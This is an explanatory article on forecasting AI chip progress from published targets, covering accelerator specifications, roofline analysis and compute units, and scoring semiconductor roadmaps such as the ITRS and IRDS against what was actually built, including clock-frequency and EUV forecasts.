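# Forecasting AI hardware progress from announced research targets and bottlenecks

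## What limits an AI chip, and what kinds of target are announced

Forecasting AI hardware progress from announced targets means using what governments, industry bodies and chip makers publish about future hardware to estimate how much computing power AI developers will have, and when. This material includes performance goals for research programmes, product schedules, plans to enlarge factories, and engineers' statements that one component limits the rest. Developers train and run AI systems on specialised chips, so chip forecasts are used to forecast AI itself.

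A forecaster can also ignore every announcement and extend past growth. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to *AI chips*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Extending that growth takes little work and gives a trend baseline, which an announcement has to improve on to be useful. Announcements can also be right in one respect and wrong in another. A machine may reach the promised speed three years late, or reach it on time through a technique that nobody had proposed. It therefore helps to ask four questions about each case: whether the hardware reached the announced level, whether it did so on time, whether the announcement named the right bottleneck, and whether engineers used the technique they had announced.

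### What the specifications measure

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor designed to do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. This design suits deep learning because a deep learning model is "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications", according to JAX's *All About Rooflines*, a guide for engineers who program such chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's GPUs (chips descended from graphics processors), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series among the leading examples.

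The headline specification is FLOP/s. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on non-integer numbers, and FLOP/s is how many of them the chip performs each second. Makers usually quote trillions, written TFLOP/s. Memory needs two further figures. Capacity is how many bytes the chip's memory can hold, and memory bandwidth is how many bytes a second the chip can move between that memory and its arithmetic units. Three Nvidia chips show how differently these numbers can move:

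| Chip | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Peak arithmetic on 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | about 2,000 TFLOP/s |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | about 2,000 TFLOP/s |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | about 4,500 TFLOP/s |

The memory figures come from *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specification pages from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The arithmetic figures for the H100 and H200 are Nvidia's ratings, rounded. The B200 figure is half of the 9,000 TFLOP/s that SemiAnalysis lists for 4-bit numbers.

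Large models run on many chips at once, so the interconnect (the links that carry data between chips, racks and buildings) is a separate specification. Engineers judge it by bandwidth and by latency, the delay before data arrives. NVLink, Nvidia's link on the H100, has seven times the bandwidth of PCIe 5.0, the general-purpose connection in ordinary servers, according to an older Epoch report copied on Longterm Wiki. Latency matters most when chips must wait for one another many times a second. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on running language models, describes a machine by four numbers: arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delay in synchronising chips.

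Energy efficiency is measured in operations per joule, which equals FLOP/s per watt because a watt is one joule a second. A chip that performs 4,500 trillion operations a second on 1,000 watts, roughly what one AI chip draws at full load, gets 4.5 trillion operations from each joule. Epoch AI gives two inconsistent rates of improvement for leading chips: about 40% a year, which would double efficiency in about 2.1 years, and one doubling every 2.7 years. Epoch also finds that the B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as Nvidia's A100 of 2020, which fits the slower rate better. All these figures are based on chips' ratings, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, calls for efficiency figures based on delivered performance instead.

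### Arithmetic, memory or communication

Engineers have a standard method, the roofline model, for finding out which specification matters for a given task. Argonne National Laboratory's *Tools Roofline* (2026), a set of training slides, frames it as a comparison of two times: how long the chip needs for the arithmetic, and how long it needs to move the data. If the two overlap perfectly, the longer one sets the pace. What decides the matter is the task's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory:

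attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

An H100's memory supplies 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so a task that performs 100 operations per byte can reach at most 335 TFLOP/s, about a sixth of the chip's rated 2,000. Doubling the chip's arithmetic units would not make the task run faster. An H200 has the same peak rating but faster memory, so the same task can reach 480 TFLOP/s, over 40% more. Arithmetic becomes the limit on an H100 only above about 600 operations per byte (2,000 divided by 3.35).

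Arithmetic limits a task when memory supplies data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units constantly busy. Memory limits it when those units sit idle until data arrives. Communication limits it when the work runs on many chips and they spend longer exchanging partial results than calculating, so adding chips no longer speeds it up proportionately. JAX's *How to Scale Your Model* warns that a single processor rated at 500 trillion operations a second can easily end up achieving only a tenth of that if it has to keep moving a model's parameters around in memory. Memory capacity limits speed less directly, because a model too big for one chip's memory has to run on several, which adds traffic on the interconnect.

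The bottleneck therefore depends on both the task and the chip. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, finds that memory and communication often limit performance more than peak arithmetic does, and that long inputs can turn an arithmetic-heavy job into a bandwidth-limited one. The usual example of a bandwidth-limited task is decode, the phase in which a language model produces its output one token (word fragment) at a time. The chip's design matters as much. Groq's processors keep their data in on-chip memory, and *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* lists them with 150 TB/s of bandwidth and no separate memory stacks. A forecast of memory-stack bandwidth would be of very little use for chips of this type.

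### How the parts come together

Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, divide chipmaking into design, fabrication and packaging. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer. As an indication of the pace, Google deployed its second TPU version 27 months after the first, and the third and fourth each came 15 months after the version before. The designer sends a detailed physical layout to a factory, where machines build up the circuits on a silicon wafer about 300 mm across. They deposit, pattern and etch layer after layer, in hundreds of steps. Workers at a packaging plant then cut the wafer into rectangular logic dies, which do the arithmetic.

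A logic die needs fast memory close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of memory dies with electrical connections through the silicon, and it gives the processor far more bandwidth than ordinary memory. Advanced packaging joins logic dies and HBM stacks into one module. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses a version called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which sets them side by side on a thin connecting layer called an interposer. The H100's module has one logic die surrounded by six HBM stacks, although its most common versions ship with only five switched on. A substrate, a circuit board and final assembly complete the accelerator. A data centre's network switches, host processors, cooling and power supply are separate purchases.

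Few companies can supply these parts. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips and also does the CoWoS packaging, while Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the HBM. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and package them with the HBM roughly 8 weeks before. These lags apply to existing factories, and building new ones takes much longer. A shortage of any one part holds up the whole module, so few accelerators may reach customers even when wafers are plentiful.

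### Comparing one chip with another

A number format sets how many bits represent each number. Formats with more bits are more precise but take more storage and computation, and AI developers have moved towards shorter ones. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles a chip's throughput, so a peak throughput figure is meaningless unless the format is given.

Comparing chips' advertised speeds can mislead when the speeds refer to different number formats. With 8-bit numbers, the B200 performs about 4,500 TFLOP/s, 2.25 times the H100's 2,000. An advertisement could make the B200 look 4.5 times as fast by comparing its 4-bit speed, 9,000 TFLOP/s, with the H100's 8-bit speed. One way to correct for this, which Epoch uses when it works out *Chip performance per dollar*, is to multiply operations by bit width. This gives 9,000 × 4 = 36,000 for the B200 and 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 for the H100, which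 is again a ratio of 2.25.

Halving the number of bits does not always double a chip's throughput. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs Supercharge MoE AI, Boosting Performance Up to 10X* gives 5.76 PFLOP/s (5,760 TFLOP/s) in 32-bit arithmetic for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, or 80 TFLOP/s for each GPU. Three halvings, from 32 bits to 4, should increase throughput eightfold, but the 4-bit figure is more than a hundred times the 32-bit one. This is mostly because specialised matrix units do the 4-bit work and general-purpose units do the 32-bit work. Makers may also quote a "sparse" figure, which assumes that the chip can skip some of the numbers and is typically twice the "dense" one.

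Common AI number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Any past growth in headline FLOP/s that came from shorter formats cannot recur, but a forecaster who extends the headline trend assumes that it will.

To add up different chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip counts alone are misleading. The number of TPUs shipped by Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. The word "GPU" is also used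 inconsistently. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke in late 2025 of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, he was counting each of the two dies in a package separately, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains.

The H100-equivalent compares chips only by peak arithmetic speed, so an H200 counts as one H100 despite having 76% more memory. Well-tuned programs commonly reach only a third to a half of that peak. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index for Epoch that adds memory and communication between chips. According to a Russian news article on the work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already stored and adds about 1,000 new ones. By that measure, one GB300, a later Blackwell chip, is worth eight H200s, a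 far bigger lead than it has in peak 8-bit arithmetic.

The measured growth of the total stock of AI chips depends on the unit used. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) calculated that from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the stock grew 2.6 times in 8-bit operations but 4.6 times in inference capacity. The inference capacity index is also a modeled estimate, and it doesn't account for software maturity. In a check on the language model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the throughput that the index implied.

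### Five kinds of announcement

A research target is a level of performance, efficiency or cost that a programme aims to reach by a stated date. Governments, their research agencies and, less often, company laboratories issue these targets, usually five to ten years ahead. In 2008 a study group working for DARPA, the US military's research agency, examined how to build a machine by 2015 that would perform 10^18 operations a second on about 20 megawatts, which works out to 50 billion operations per joule. The target was for 64-bit arithmetic, so it does not compare directly with the 8-bit figures of today's AI chips.

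Industry bodies publish technology roadmaps, which are tables of the device characteristics they expect or require in each future year. Chip makers' associations from several regions produced the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which covered about fifteen years ahead and included characteristics such as transistor dimensions and operating voltages. Its tables described components that any manufacturer might build, and no single company had promised to deliver them.

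A product roadmap is one company's public schedule of its coming chips and their specifications, typically one to three years out. OpenAI's presentation of its Jalapeño chip in August 2026 is a short-range example. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reports a compute die with six HBM stacks, 15.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and volume production no earlier than 2027. OpenAI also claimed 1.5 to 1.9 times as much throughput per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, but it ran the tests itself and chose the unit. Per package, the GB300 was still 20 to 25% ahead.

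In supply plans, TSMC, the memory makers and other suppliers tell investors how much they intend to expand output, mostly over the next year or two and somewhat further ahead for new factories. In early 2024, TSMC said it planned to double its CoWoS capacity within the year. Outsiders have trouble checking this because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI relies on analysts' figures of 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 35,000–40,000 a year later.

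A declared bottleneck often has no date attached. Researchers or companies state which component currently limits performance or output, and any forecast is in the remedy they propose. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) names memory and interconnect latency as the main obstacles in decode. It recommends work on high-bandwidth flash storage, processing close to memory, 3D stacking and faster links, but gives no date for when any of these might reach a product. Suppliers also declare bottlenecks in output. In December 2025 a Micron executive described the gap between memory demand and supply as the most significant he had seen in 25 years. Micron gains from high memory prices, so a forecaster would want independent evidence of the shortage before relying on the remark.

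## Why an announcement might predict progress, and why it might mislead

People who announce future hardware usually know more about it than outsiders do, which is a reason to use their announcements in a forecast. They also usually gain something if others believe them, which is a reason to check the announcements against a forecast made without them.

### Inside knowledge and long lead times

A chip maker knows which designs its engineers have finished, tested or abandoned. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, had this advantage when he forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for at least ten years. The forecast proved quite accurate. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, attributes part of the accuracy of Moore's predictions to his position inside the industry. The last data point in the 1965 paper was a chip that his employer,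 Fairchild, had not yet released, and Moore reckoned he was "a year or two" ahead of most people. A lead of that length helps much more with a product roadmap, which covers about the same period, than with a research target ten years away.

Long development times can extend the period over which announcements help predict progress. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* describes workshops held in 1987 and 1988 to plan SEMATECH, a consortium of US chip makers partly funded by the Defense Department. One workshop dealt with lithography, the process that prints circuit patterns on a wafer. New lithography machines took so long to develop that the planners had to choose among the options quickly to meet their goals for 1993. When hardware needs five years of preparation, an announcement for three years ahead describes work already under way, while one for ten years ahead mostly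 describes an intention.

According to ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition IRC Overview* (2013), typically challenges one to seven years away involved technologies that engineers already knew and later ones depended on breakthroughs. A forecaster should therefore not expect one accuracy rate to hold for a whole roadmap.

### How a shared roadmap coordinates an industry

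An announcement can also help cause the progress it describes. A chip factory needs lithography machines, materials and measuring tools from many companies, all ready for the same generation of chips. A supplier that finishes early has to wait for the slowest one before it can sell much. Before 1992, according to the trade publication 3D InCites, each supplier planned from its own customers' requests and cared little about whether its products fitted with other suppliers'. A shared roadmap gives suppliers a common date to plan for.

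Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, argues that this changed the speed of the industry. In 1992, SEMATECH set out to cut the time between generations of manufacturing technology, called nodes, from three years to two. Chip makers and their suppliers used the roadmap to work out what the next node would require and when each part had to be ready. They then put more research into the parts most likely to cause delays.

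Competition reinforces a shared target date. If a company expects its rivals to have the next node in two years, it has to aim for two years as well, even if a slower pace would be more profitable for everyone. Flamm argues that companies followed Moore's law for this reason before any roadmap existed. The international roadmap's committee accepted that the roadmap was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies measured one another against it.

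Targets also attract funding. Spencer and Seidel report that the US government used the national roadmap to help set its priorities for semiconductor research, and that SEMATECH adopted it as its strategic plan. Extra funding makes a solution to a named problem more likely.

The argument that announcements predict progress because they coordinate work is strongest for industry-wide roadmaps. One company's product roadmap can align its own suppliers and customers, but its competitors have no reason to help it succeed. If an announcement names a bottleneck but no target date, suppliers know which problem to work on but not when a solution is needed.

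### Incentives, forgotten failures and the wrong measure

In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), the historian Christophe Lécuyer argues that Moore designed his law partly to sell his companies' chips and to beat their competitors. Intel could keep to the law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines, so Moore and his closest associates promoted it throughout the industry and established the roadmaps. Because the same prediction served both to market chips and to coordinate the industry, a commercial motive alone is not enough reason to dismiss an announcement.

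The likely direction of the error depends on the audience. A company that wants customers to wait for its next chip has reason to promise high performance and an early date. A research programme that wants funds has reason to present its chosen bottleneck as the decisive one. A supplier speaking to investors may prefer a modest plan that it can exceed. A forecaster who cuts every announced figure by the same percentage would correct some of these errors and make others worse.

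Selection is harder to see, because failed predictions tend to drop out of the record. Moore's 1975 graph of chip complexity contained no chips from 1965 to 1968. He later explained that he wanted to plot the limit of what was possible, and few products of the time had come close to it. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Intel's other co-founder, reprinted the graph in two widely read magazine articles without that qualification. Readers saw almost twenty years of uninterrupted growth, although, according to Mollick, the missing chips would have fallen below the line.

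Moore also revised his law in 1975, from a doubling every year to a doubling about every two years. Treating both versions as one successful prediction gives him credit for the revision. To avoid the same mistake with hardware, an analyst should start from a list of announcements compiled when they were made, including chips that were later cancelled and techniques that were later abandoned.

An industry can also meet its target while other measures of progress stagnate. New nodes kept arriving every two years after 2003–2004, but heat and power limits slowed the growth in processor speed. Manufacturers used the cheaper transistors to put several processors on one chip, which made software harder to write. An accurate forecast of transistor numbers could still have misled its users into expecting much faster programs. Similarly, an AI chip maker can reach a FLOP/s target without making decode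 any faster.

Engineers may work around a named bottleneck instead of removing it. Many in the industry expected photolithography, which prints circuits with light, to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some companies developed expensive replacements. Improvements kept photolithography in use long after that. Anyone who based a forecast on the expected barrier would have wrongly predicted either a slowdown or a change of technique.

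### Targets that were not meant as forecasts

Some announcements were never meant as predictions. The committee behind the 2013 roadmap called it "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus, and based its main targets partly on the economic case for keeping up the historical rate of progress.

The committee also colour-coded each figure by its confidence in it. For some entries, manufacturers had or knew of a workable solution, and for others they had an interim one that would let production start. Red meant that nobody knew how to manufacture the device. According to ITRS, red figures were warnings, not targets, and it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number in the tables as sure to happen. The committee used red both for values that the experts expected the industry to reach eventually, perhaps late, and for values they expected it never to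 reach, because progress would stop or a workaround would make the figure irrelevant.

Given these statements, a missed red figure was not a false prediction by the committee. But forecasters do use roadmap figures as predictions, so it is fair to test how well they work. The committee considered the targets reasonable guidelines for forecasting where manufacturers knew of a solution or an acceptable workaround. The fairest procedure is to score those entries as forecasts and, for red entries, to check separately whether the expected obstacle appeared. An analyst has to settle this before looking at the results, because it is otherwise tempting to count hits as successful forecasts but excuse misses on the grounds that the figures were only targets.

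### Four questions and a trend baseline

Moore's 1975 forecast shows how much the answers to the four questions, on level, date, bottleneck and route, can differ. He expected growth in components per chip to slow by about 1980 because a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device (CCD), packed components almost as densely as possible, which left little for clever circuit design to contribute. CCD memories then failed because background radiation disturbed them.

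| Question | What to compare | Moore's 1975 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The announced and achieved figures, in the same units and under the same conditions | Missed: chips had fewer components than he predicted, although he was right about the new doubling time |
| Date | The announced and actual dates of the same milestone | Missed: growth slowed almost at once |
| Bottleneck | The limit he named and the one that actually held back progress | Right: circuit design soon had little more to contribute |
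| Route | The announced technique and the one that engineers used | Wrong: CCD memories failed |

The assessments in the table follow from Mollick's account. Someone who looked only at the doubling time would have called the forecast a success.

A result meets an announced target only if both use the same measure, so a 4-bit speed cannot fulfil a promise about 8-bit speed. The date a target is met depends on the milestone used, because a laboratory demonstration, a first shipment and volume production can be years apart. The US roadmap of 1992 listed its entries by the start of production, but some of the figures described each generation at maturity. The best evidence about a claimed bottleneck is what happens when engineers relieve it. If performance hardly improves, something else was the limit. An announcement can also be right about the level but wrong about the route. The SEMATECH planners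 of 1987–88 considered X-rays for printing features of 0.35 micrometres and had no plan to extend an existing optical method that far, but the industry chose the optical method in 1994.

An announcement can be exactly right about both performance and date without being useful to a forecaster. Suppose that in 2020 a company sells a chip with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and that the bandwidth of such chips has been doubling every two years. The company announces a 16 TB/s chip for 2024 and delivers it on time. A forecaster who had never read the announcement would have reached the same figure by extending the trend through two doublings, from 4 to 8 to 16.

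The comparison can be put as a subtraction, with each error expressed as a share of the actual result:

added value = error of the trend baseline − error of the announcement

A target that the company misses can improve a forecast more than one it meets. In the example, the announcement and the baseline both have zero error, so the announcement adds nothing. If the company had instead announced 24 TB/s and delivered 22, the announcement would have been 9% too high, but the baseline of 16 would have been 27% too low. The announcement would then have reduced the forecast error by 18 percentage points.

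The result depends on the baseline. If the forecaster had assumed a doubling every three years, the baseline for 2024 would have been about 10 TB/s, and the original target of 16 TB/s would have looked impressive. The analyst should therefore base the baseline only on data from before the announcement and choose the method without knowing the outcome.

Many roadmap figures were close to the baseline because they were set by extending the past trend. In the 1992 table that Spencer and Seidel reproduce, the capacity of memory chips rises fourfold every three years, from 16 megabits in 1992 to 16 gigabits in 2007. When experts met to update the roadmap in 1994, they doubted that this pace could last but could not agree on how it would slow, so they assumed that it would continue for another 15 years. By contrast, the 1991 MicroTech 2000 workshop had called for a one-gigabit chip of a faster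 type of memory by 2000, four years before the date for such a chip in the 1992 table. Only a target that departs from the trend, as this one did, can show whether the people who announced it knew something beyond the trend.

An announcement that matches the trend may still give a forecaster reason to be more confident that growth will not stall. Testing this would require checking, across many cases, whether trends broke down less often when companies had publicly promised to continue them.

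### Did the announcement cause the progress?

A roadmap that only extends the existing trend adds nothing to a forecast, although the trend might have faltered without it. Conversely, a company may predict its own next chip accurately because it knows the design, even if the announcement has no effect on progress. A forecaster can use a reliable announcement without knowing whether it influences progress. The difference matters when conditions change, for instance if companies stop coordinating, and to a government that hopes to speed up progress by publishing a target.

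The move to a new node every two years is the main evidence that roadmaps have an effect. The 1994 roadmap still showed nodes about three years apart, but the 250-nanometre node arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition adopted the two-year interval. The 1994 schedule got the date wrong, but it may have succeeded as part of a campaign to move faster. Effective coordination can therefore make a published schedule less accurate.

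Global competition was also growing at the time, and Flamm accepts that it contributed. Later roadmaps called for a return to three-year intervals, but companies mostly ignored them up to 2009. Flamm attributes this to no company daring to slow down first. That is plausible, but it also suggests that rivalry set the pace and that the published schedule had limited influence on it. Mollick says foreign competition played a critical part in keeping progress steady from the late 1970s, well before the first national roadmap. As an official, Flamm had also helped shape US policy on opening SEMATECH to foreign companies, so he was judging a programme he had taken part in.

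Even if the roadmap caused the whole acceleration, the measured effect on prices was moderate. Flamm attributes about half of the fall in quality-adjusted microprocessor prices in the late 1990s to cheaper manufacturing, and perhaps a sixth to a third of that half, or 8% to 17% of the total fall, to the faster arrival of nodes. He thinks half understates manufacturing's contribution, because smaller features made chips better as well as cheaper.

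To test whether targets cause progress or only predict it, an analyst would need to compare technologies that were improving at the same rate before some of them received a public target. If those with targets then sped up more than the rest, the targets probably had an effect. Such groups are hard to find because industries choose targets where they already expect progress, and Flamm knew of no global high-technology industry besides semiconductors that coordinated its manufacturing in such detail. Chips made from materials other than silicon are a possible comparison group because the 1992 roadmap left them out, but they also differed from silicon chips in many other ways.

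Published targets can also be compared with private forecasts. A forecast kept inside a company can draw on everything its engineers know, but it cannot coordinate outside suppliers or attract public money. If private forecasts proved as accurate as published targets of similar ambition, inside knowledge would be enough to explain the accuracy. If companies met published targets more often than private forecasts, publication may have helped, although the companies might also have tried harder to avoid the embarrassment of failing publicly.

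## The semiconductor industry's roadmaps against what was built

Chip makers have published industry-wide roadmaps for more than thirty years, long enough to compare even the most distant targets with what happened. The US Semiconductor Industry Association started the series in 1992. Experts from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan later joined, and the national roadmap became the ITRS. In May 2016 IEEE, the engineers' professional association, began sponsoring a broader successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). IEEE counts the 2017 edition as the first. *New Roadmap for Microelectronics* (2025), a conference paper introducing another industry plan, describes a void and years of disjointed efforts after the ITRS ended, although new IRDS editions came out during that time.

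Unlike the 2013 committee, some organisers have openly presented the roadmaps as forecasts. The foreword to ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) offers predictions of the industry's main trends over 15 years. In *IRDS Industry Cooperation Update*, Gargini (2025), who chairs the IRDS, calls it "a set of predictions", also over 15 years.

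### How engineers filled in the tables

In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas. According to Spencer and Seidel, they already had a draft of the headline figures, in which feature sizes and chip complexity followed historical trends. Eleven working groups, on subjects such as lithography and packaging, started from these figures and worked out what each technology would need. The participants debated the drafts until they agreed. The engineers' own knowledge therefore went mostly into the lists of needs and possible solutions.

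The IRDS has kept this division of labour. For IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Lithography* (2020), a separate team set the dimensions that future devices would require. Lithography specialists then answered polls on which techniques could print them and when. They also coloured each cell in the roadmap's tables. White meant a single exposure with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, the newest way to print circuits, would be enough. Yellow meant manufacturing solutions were known. For holes and similar patterns, red meant even two EUV exposures would not reach the required size. The ITRS had used red more broadly, for anything nobody knew how to manufacture.

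### The 1992 table for 2007

The last column of the 1992 table was for 2007, fifteen years ahead.

| 1992 entry for 2007 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Features of 0.10 micrometres (100 nm) | Logic chip makers reached the 90 nm node around 2003 and the 45 nm node in 2007 | Beaten by about four years |
| DRAM (main memory) chips of 16 gigabits | Mass production began in the second half of the 2010s | Missed by about a decade |
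| Logic chips of 1,250 mm², DRAM chips of 1,000 mm² | Exposure tools could still print at most 858 mm² at once in 2020 | Missed |
| Wafers of 200 to 400 mm | 300 mm became the standard | Right, but the range was very wide |

The feature-size dates are counted from the 250 nm node of 1997 at the two-year pace that Flamm described. The comparison is approximate because node names were already becoming labels rather than measurements of any part of a chip, but the industry clearly beat the target.

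Chip makers beat the target for feature size but missed the one for memory by a wide margin. The memory target also depended on larger chips and better memory design, so a forecaster who checked only feature sizes would have been misled. The table required DRAM capacity to grow 1,024-fold between 1992 and 2007. Shrinking features from 0.5 to 0.10 micrometres would fit 25 times as many into the same area, and enlarging the chip from 132 to 1,000 mm² would multiply that by 7.6, for a total factor of about 190. Better memory design would have had to supply a further factor of more than five. Even in 2020, an exposure tool could not print a 1,000 mm² chip in one piece.

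The wafer-size entry became useful only in 1994, when the roadmap's organisers settled on 300 mm for the generations from 0.18 to 0.13 micrometres. Equipment makers needed a common size to build for, so the entry was as much a decision as a prediction.

### The red brick wall

Chip makers ran ahead of schedule, so they also reached technical problems sooner. The 1999 ITRS warned that many solutions needed for the 100 nm node did not exist. So many cells in its tables were red that the committee wrote of a potential "Red Brick Wall" that could block further shrinking by 2005. The 2001 ITRS moved that date up to as early as 2003 because progress had kept accelerating.

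One of the main problems was the gate insulator, the thin layer that separates a transistor's control electrode from the channel where current flows. Engineers made it thinner with each generation to keep good control over the channel, until electrons tunnelled through it and the transistor leaked current. A material with a higher dielectric constant (a "high-k" material) gives the same control with a thicker layer, which leaks less. The 2001 roadmap suggested that low-power chips might need such a material by around 2005. Engineers had been looking for one since the mid-1990s, and Intel began selling chips that used it in 2007.

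The committee therefore identified a real bottleneck and the right remedy, but its date for the remedy was about two years early. Manufacturers still introduced new nodes in 2003 and 2005, before the new insulator was ready, and accepted more leakage in the meantime. The red cells did not mark the end of shrinking, but a forecaster who ignored them would have been badly surprised by what happened to processor speed.

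### The clock-frequency forecast

A processor's clock frequency is the number of cycles it completes each second. Until 2000 the ITRS assumed frequency would double with every generation. A factor of 1.4 came from faster transistors, and another 1.4 came from dividing the work into shorter steps, so that each cycle involved less work. The committee then cut its forecast of annual growth from 41% in 2001 to 4% in 2013.

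The table applies each rate to Intel's November 2004 Xeon processor, which ran at 3.8 GHz (3.8 billion cycles a second).

| ITRS edition | Projected growth a year | Frequency after ten years, starting from 3.8 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 41% | about 118 GHz |
| 2005 | 17% | about 18 GHz |
| 2007 | 8% | about 8 GHz |
| 2013 | 4% | about 5.6 GHz |

Standard commercial processors had still not doubled that frequency ten years later, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*. They were therefore below 7.6 GHz, which is compatible with only the last of the four rates.

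The cause was heat. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size. Capacitance falls to 0.7, and frequency can rise by a factor of 1.4. If voltage also falls to 0.7, its square falls to about 0.5, so each transistor uses half as much power. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, and the chip runs no hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues in 1974. If voltage stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation.

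Supply voltage stopped falling because transistors do not switch off completely. Each has a threshold voltage at which it turns on, and lowering that threshold lets far more current leak through when the transistor is supposed to be off. Reducing the supply voltage without lowering the threshold makes the transistor slower. High-k insulators reduced leakage through the gate but did not solve this problem.

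All of this was publicly known. The 1974 paper mentioned that leakage would not scale. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, showed a conference a chart comparing the power density of processors with that of a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun. The 2001 ITRS stated that frequency could not keep doubling with each generation. It mainly cited limits on how finely designers could divide the work, but it also mentioned the cost of removing heat.

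The 2005 edition still projected that frequency would grow 17% a year through 2022, in line with expected transistor speed. The committee did not add a chip's total power to its list of limits on frequency until 2007. That year's edition started from 4.7 GHz and allowed frequency to grow by a factor of at most 1.25 per generation. It kept the 17% target for individual transistors, so the roadmap now separated transistor speed from the speed a whole chip could reach without overheating.

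The committee missed both the level and the date. Engineers had identified the bottleneck decades earlier, but the roadmap's figures did not reflect its effect until about three years after frequencies had stalled. The roadmap was no better than the trend baseline, since its rate of 41% just continued the historical doubling. The committee's warning not to treat every figure as certain is a weak defence of the 2005 figures, because the slowdown had already begun when the committee published them.

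### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. For many years chip makers used light with a wavelength of 193 nm, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. EUV had been on the industry's roadmaps since 2001. A corrected chart in ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2003) lists it as a possible solution for the 45 nm DRAM node, along with 157 nm light, 193 nm light with immersion (a layer of water between lens and wafer), and several methods that use electron beams or print without a mask.

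Samsung and TSMC first used EUV machines in production in 2018, at the 7 nm node, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits*. That was 17 years after EUV entered the roadmaps and five nodes later than 45 nm. The industry kept shrinking circuits without EUV because engineers found ways to print finer patterns with 193 nm light. One was multiple patterning, which builds up a dense pattern in two or four steps, each coarse enough for the older machines. This added steps and cost, but manufacturers understood it and could use it immediately.

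The roadmap was therefore right that the industry would adopt EUV, but adoption came much later than forecast, and the need for EUV was less urgent than it had seemed. The forecast became much more accurate as the date approached. ITRS (2015) listed EUV as an option from 2019 for lines with half-pitches of 14 to 20 nm, and manufacturers started using it a year earlier. By the end of 2021, more than 100 EUV machines were in operation, according to IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2022 Edition Lithography* (2022). Chip makers still use multiple patterning and are likely to combine it with EUV.

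Most of the competing techniques did worse. The 2015 table listed directed self-assembly, in which materials arrange themselves into fine patterns, as another option from 2019. Five years later, universities were doing most of the remaining work on it. In 2020 the IRDS team expected flash memory makers to adopt nanoimprint, which stamps patterns onto the wafer, that year or the next if pilot production succeeded, but the 2022 edition reported an apparent delay. A roadmap that lists five or six candidates will often include the eventual winner, so it deserves little credit for doing so unless it identified which one was expected to win.

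### Half-pitch and on-chip memory

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line in a repeating pattern to the next. It is an actual dimension, so it is a better measure of shrinking than a node's name. The dates for the finest metal wiring on logic chips moved as follows.

| Half-pitch of logic wiring | Date in the 2015 ITRS | Date in the 2020 IRDS |
|---|---|---|
| 18 nm | 2017 | 2018 |
| 12 nm | 2019 | 2022 |
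| 10 nm | 2021 | 2025 |
| 8 nm | between 2021 and 2024 | 2028 |
| 6 nm | 2024 | none: shrinking ends at 8 nm |

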